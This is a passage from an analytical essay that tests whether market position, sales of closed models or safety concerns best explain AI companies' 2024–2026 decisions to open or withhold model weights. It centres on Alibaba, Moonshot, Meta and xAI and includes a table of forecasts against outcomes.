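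Alibaba earns most of its money from shopping and cloud computing, and Qwen4-Max did not clearly lead even the open models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that it scored 48.5 on a programming test, compared with 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Yet Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised to open only the smaller Qwen4 models. In August it had opened the previous version, Qwen3.8-Max, the first in the Max line with public weights, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (PyTorchKR, 2026).

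Computing power may explain both decisions. Moonshot had so little that it stopped accepting new subscribers within days of K3's launch. Other hosts could serve the customers Moonshot had to turn away and pay Moonshot a share. Alibaba runs China's leading cloud business and can serve many more customers itself, so publishing its best weights would help competing clouds.

This account is plausible, but it adds a factor to the rule after the results were known, and a rule that gains a factor with every exception can explain anything. Forecasts would test it more fairly. If computing power is the reason, Moonshot should become less open as it acquires more chips, and Alibaba should be willing to release Qwen4-Max's weights once it has a better model to sell.

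Alibaba may also have kept Qwen4-Max's weights private for safety, though it did not cite any remaining danger as its reason. It said that it had removed material meant to improve attack skills from the model's training and had added training to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Moonshot made similar cuts to K3.1 Pro's hacking data, but then released that model's weights.

### Why Meta opened some models while selling others

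Meta had been selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 for a month when it returned to open weights in August 2026. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg promising "aggressive pricing" against OpenAI and Anthropic. Selling access was compatible with releasing weights because Meta did each with different models. Muse Glimmer was small enough for a personal computer, and by the time Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, customers could buy access to the stronger Muse Wonder.

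Meta also had an opening in the market. Lambert wrote that before that week in October, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. He also found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and performance. Businesses were growing wary of their AI bills, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Meta could therefore be the leading American supplier of open models while still trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in closed ones. Developers who started with the free model might later pay for Muse Wonder.

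Meta could also earn money from the open model. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered the weights through their clouds. All three far exceed the licence's revenue limit, so they presumably need Meta's agreement to sell access to the model.

Zuckerberg gave a different reason in Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), saying he worried more about centralisation than about any specific risk other people discussed. He also said Meta was resuming open releases because its new laboratory was up and running. Axios had reported that plan in April, so Meta may have intended to mix open and closed models all along. His August essay never mentions advertising, as PPC Land pointed out, although Meta's advertising business lets it give models away.

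The commercial explanation doesn't account for the timing. When Meta replaced the original Muse Spark in July, it could have released the old model's weights for the same commercial reasons, but it didn't.

### What the rule would have forecast

The rule's two halves conflict when a company is behind and also sells its model. The table applies them separately to Meta's and xAI's decisions.

| Decision | Forecast if being behind matters most | Forecast if selling the model matters most | Outcome |
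|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, 2024 | Open | Closed | Open |
| Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 | Open | Open | Open |
| Grok-2 at its 2024 launch | Open | Closed | Closed for a year |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Open | Unclear | Closed |
| Grok 3 after its retirement in May 2026 | Open | Open | Closed |
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Muse Wonder | Closed | Closed | Closed |
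| Muse Ember | Open | Closed | Closed |

Whether a company sells a model gives the right forecast of openness in six of the nine rows, compared with four for whether the company is behind its competitors. Someone going by sales alone in 2024 would have expected Meta to keep opening models until it began to charge for them, and xAI, which charged for Grok from the start, to keep its current models closed. That was a better forecast of xAI's policy than Musk's suggestion of a six-month delay. The same rule would have wrongly predicted that Grok-1 would stay closed, though xAI published only the base model and replaced it 11 days later. It also wrongly predicts that Grok 3 would be open by now, because xAI no longer sells it but still hasn't opened it.

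Muse Spark was hard to judge because Meta wasn't yet selling it widely, though *Life After Llama* reported that at launch Meta was offering selected partners a preview of its API and positioning itself to compete for business customers. Muse Wonder has since provided another small test. From 4 November people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Muse Wonder, but Meta was still keeping its model closed in early December. A stronger open competitor was evidently not enough to change Meta's policy while it had paying customers.

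### How little nine decisions can prove

Six correct forecasts out of nine is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each decision would get at least six right about a quarter of the time. The decisions also influence one another, since companies respond to their rivals' releases and copy their licences. And it is easier to classify a company as "behind" or "selling" once its decision is known.

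Even if market position predicts openness well, that wouldn't show that the leaders were insincere. Zuckerberg could sincerely fear concentrated power even though Meta gains from cheap models, and Amodei could sincerely fear misuse even though Anthropic gains from keeping its models private. People may choose employers and strategies that suit their beliefs, or come to believe what suits their employer. In both cases, belief and market position predict the same release decision, so we can't tell from the decision which one led to it.

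Safety concerns may have more influence on how a company releases a model than on whether it does. Altman postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, and Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score for K3.1 Pro, but both companies still published the weights. A company that cared only about winning developers would have had less reason to accept the delay or the lower score.
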